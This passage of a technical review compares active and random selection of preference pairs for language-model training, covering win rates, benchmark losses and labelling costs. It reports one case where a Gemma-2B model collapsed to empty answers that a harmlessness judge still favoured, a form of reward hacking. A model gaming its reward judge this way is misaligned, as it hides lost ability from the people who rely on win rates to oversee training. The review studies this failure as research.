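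Random selection had a higher average than APL in 17 of the 27 combinations. APL led by more than five points in only five, and in each of those the random runs had standard deviations of 20 to 39 points across seeds. APL's largest leads therefore came from settings in which some random runs failed badly, so they are weak evidence that APL picks more informative pairs.

### Win rates that rose while ability fell

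Oh and colleagues also measured each model's average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, including tests of common sense and reading. Accuracy sometimes fell sharply while the win rate rose. With DeBERTa as judge on the harmlessness prompts, Qwen3-1.7B reached a win rate of 97.9% under random selection but lost 5.3 points of benchmark accuracy. Under APL, it reached 96.7% and lost 2.1 points.

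The clearest failure was a Gemma-2B model trained on Beaver's labels. Its answers averaged 206 characters at the start and 97 after 100 steps. By step 300, 15 of the 16 sampled answers were empty, and by step 500 all of them were. Beaver still preferred this model to the original more than 70% of the time, so the run would have looked like a success from win rates alone. An empty answer is harmless, so a judge that rewards only safety can favour it.

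Gemma-2B is also the best case for APL. On the harmlessness prompts, random selection lost an average of 9.6 points of benchmark accuracy with Beaver and 12.4 with DeBERTa, because the model collapsed under some seeds. APL gained 0.1 points with Beaver and lost 0.4 with DeBERTa, with little variation. Oh and colleagues attribute the difference to APL's filtering. They did not test the mechanism, but it may be that when a prompt gets only empty answers, its entropy is almost zero, so the first stage drops it and training stops reinforcing those answers.

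This protection was not reliable. On UltraFeedback with Skywork as judge, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points with either method. With DeBERTa as judge on the same prompts, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with APL but gained 1.1 with random selection. Random selection had six average losses of more than nine points, and APL had three. Most of these averages look like the result of one failed run in three, so the difference between the methods could easily be chance.

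APL also took 20.2 times as long as random selection, with one cycle of selection and training taking 181 seconds instead of 9 on an H200 GPU.

### How far the negative result extends

Oh and colleagues suggest that random selection does well because modern models learn so much in pre-training that their own answers are already good training material, and preference training mostly adjusts style. Liu and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation, since APL helped their smallest model but not their largest.

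Strong pre-training cannot be the whole explanation, because SEA and AERO, which use a reward ensemble, both beat random pairs in online DPO with similar models and prompts. It is more likely that APL is a weak selection rule, although the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

Oh and colleagues did not test double Thompson sampling, a confidence-band rule, or any model with more than 7 billion parameters. They acknowledge that other active rules may behave differently and that the result may not hold for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

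### Why double Thompson sampling won one test and lost another

Double Thompson sampling easily beat random selection in the 2024 DeepMind experiment but lost to it in ActiveUltraFeedback. The two experiments asked it to do different jobs:

| | Dwaracherla and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 answers from one model | One answer from each of 30 models |
| Backbone of the ensemble | Gemini Nano language model | Skywork reward model |
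| Use of the labels | The ensemble picks the best of 100 answers | DPO, or a new reward model |
| Goal | The best answer to each prompt | A dataset that trains other models well |

Measurements in ActiveUltraFeedback support part of the explanation. The average quality gap was more than three times as wide in random pairs as in the pairs that double Thompson sampling chose. Double Thompson sampling's disadvantage also depended on the training algorithm, and it disappeared with IPO.

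The following explanation is an inference. As with SEA, the difference in goals probably matters, because ranking the top few answers correctly is enough to pick the best of 100, but DPO needs contrast within each pair.

DPO cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the rule also lost when a new reward model was trained on the labels. A plausible reason is that the reward-model benchmark includes many kinds of mistake, and a dataset of strong answers contains few examples of them.

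The candidate pool probably also affects how many labels are saved. Random pairs drawn from thirty very different models already differ usefully in quality, while random pairs from a single model are likely to differ less, which makes random selection a weaker baseline.

The ensembles also started with different amounts of information about preferences. Melikidze and colleagues built theirs on a reward model with extensive preference training, so it could probably identify strong answers early and concentrate on them. The heads on Gemini Nano started with less information, so their first choices may have covered good and bad answers alike. In that case, they would have learned the broad differences before the fine ones.

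Testing these explanations would mean changing one factor at a time, for example by using the thirty-model pool to pick a best answer. The closest evidence is Liu and colleagues' comparison of rules for choosing the second answer, which supports the idea that the goal matters. But every rule they compared was active, so their results do not show whether double Thompson sampling would have done worse than random selection.

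### When saving a label is worth the computation

Suppose a label costs c, and each label also requires computation that costs g_R with random selection and g_A with active selection. Random selection needs N labels and active selection needs N/s. The total costs are equal when

$$s^*=\frac{c+g_A}{c+g_R}$$

and active selection is cheaper if its actual saving is larger than s*.

The times reported by Oh and colleagues are a computationally demanding example. If a GPU costs $3 an hour and each cycle produces one label, computation costs about 15 cents per label for active selection and 0.7 cents for random selection.

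| Price of one label | Saving needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $0.001 | 17.9-fold |
| $0.01 | 9.2-fold |
| $0.10 | 2.3-fold |
| $1 | 1.14-fold |
| $10 | 1.01-fold |

If each label costs a dollar, a method with these costs would need to cut the number of labels by an eighth to pay for itself. At a tenth of a cent per label, which is closer to the price of a short judgement by a small model, none of the savings in the earlier table would cover the method's costs. APL would not pay for itself at any of these prices, because it saved no labels.

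Oh and colleagues report their times both per cycle and per query. If one cycle covers a batch of 64 labels, computation costs 1/64 as much per label, and the break-even saving at ten cents per label falls to 1.02-fold.

ActiveUltraFeedback differs in that most of its extra computation goes into generating candidate answers. Melikidze and colleagues report about 600 GPU-hours to generate thirty answers to each of 60,000 prompts, another 600 to have the judge score them all, and 32 for the active loop. Generation and selection together take about 38 GPU-seconds per prompt. Random selection could choose two models first and generate only their answers, which would take about 2.4 GPU-seconds per prompt on average.

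Choosing 10,000 pairs actively would then take about 105 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for 60,000 random pairs. The extra 65 GPU-hours come to 4.7 GPU-seconds per label saved, close to the six to seven for SEA. At $3 an hour, this is about 0.4 cents, far less than paying a person for a label. But their AI judge takes only about 2.4 GPU-seconds to score both answers. With that judge, active selection would use more computation than it saved on labelling, although the smaller dataset would shorten the final training run.

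Active selection can save labels and still delay a project if labellers have to wait for the model to retrain before they get the next batch. Melo and colleagues point out that large projects need many labellers working in parallel and that it is impractical for such projects to update the model often.

### Few tests with new human labels

By the break-even calculation, active selection is most worthwhile when people supply the labels, but almost all the evidence comes from other sources. No study in the comparison table paid people to judge the pairs its rule chose. Gleave and Irving, like Melo and colleagues, used human judgements from existing datasets. Christiano and colleagues collected human choices during training in 2017, but for simulated robots and games.

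The 2025 and 2026 studies in the table did not change this, although Melikidze and colleagues list an interface for collecting human annotations as future work.

Existing human labels are a useful check on simulated ones, but they cannot show how people respond to a series of comparisons chosen by the model. Rules that favour uncertain pairs may give labellers harder questions, which could take longer and produce less consistent answers. If the chosen pairs take 50% longer to judge, a project that needs a third fewer labels still pays for the same amount of labelling time.
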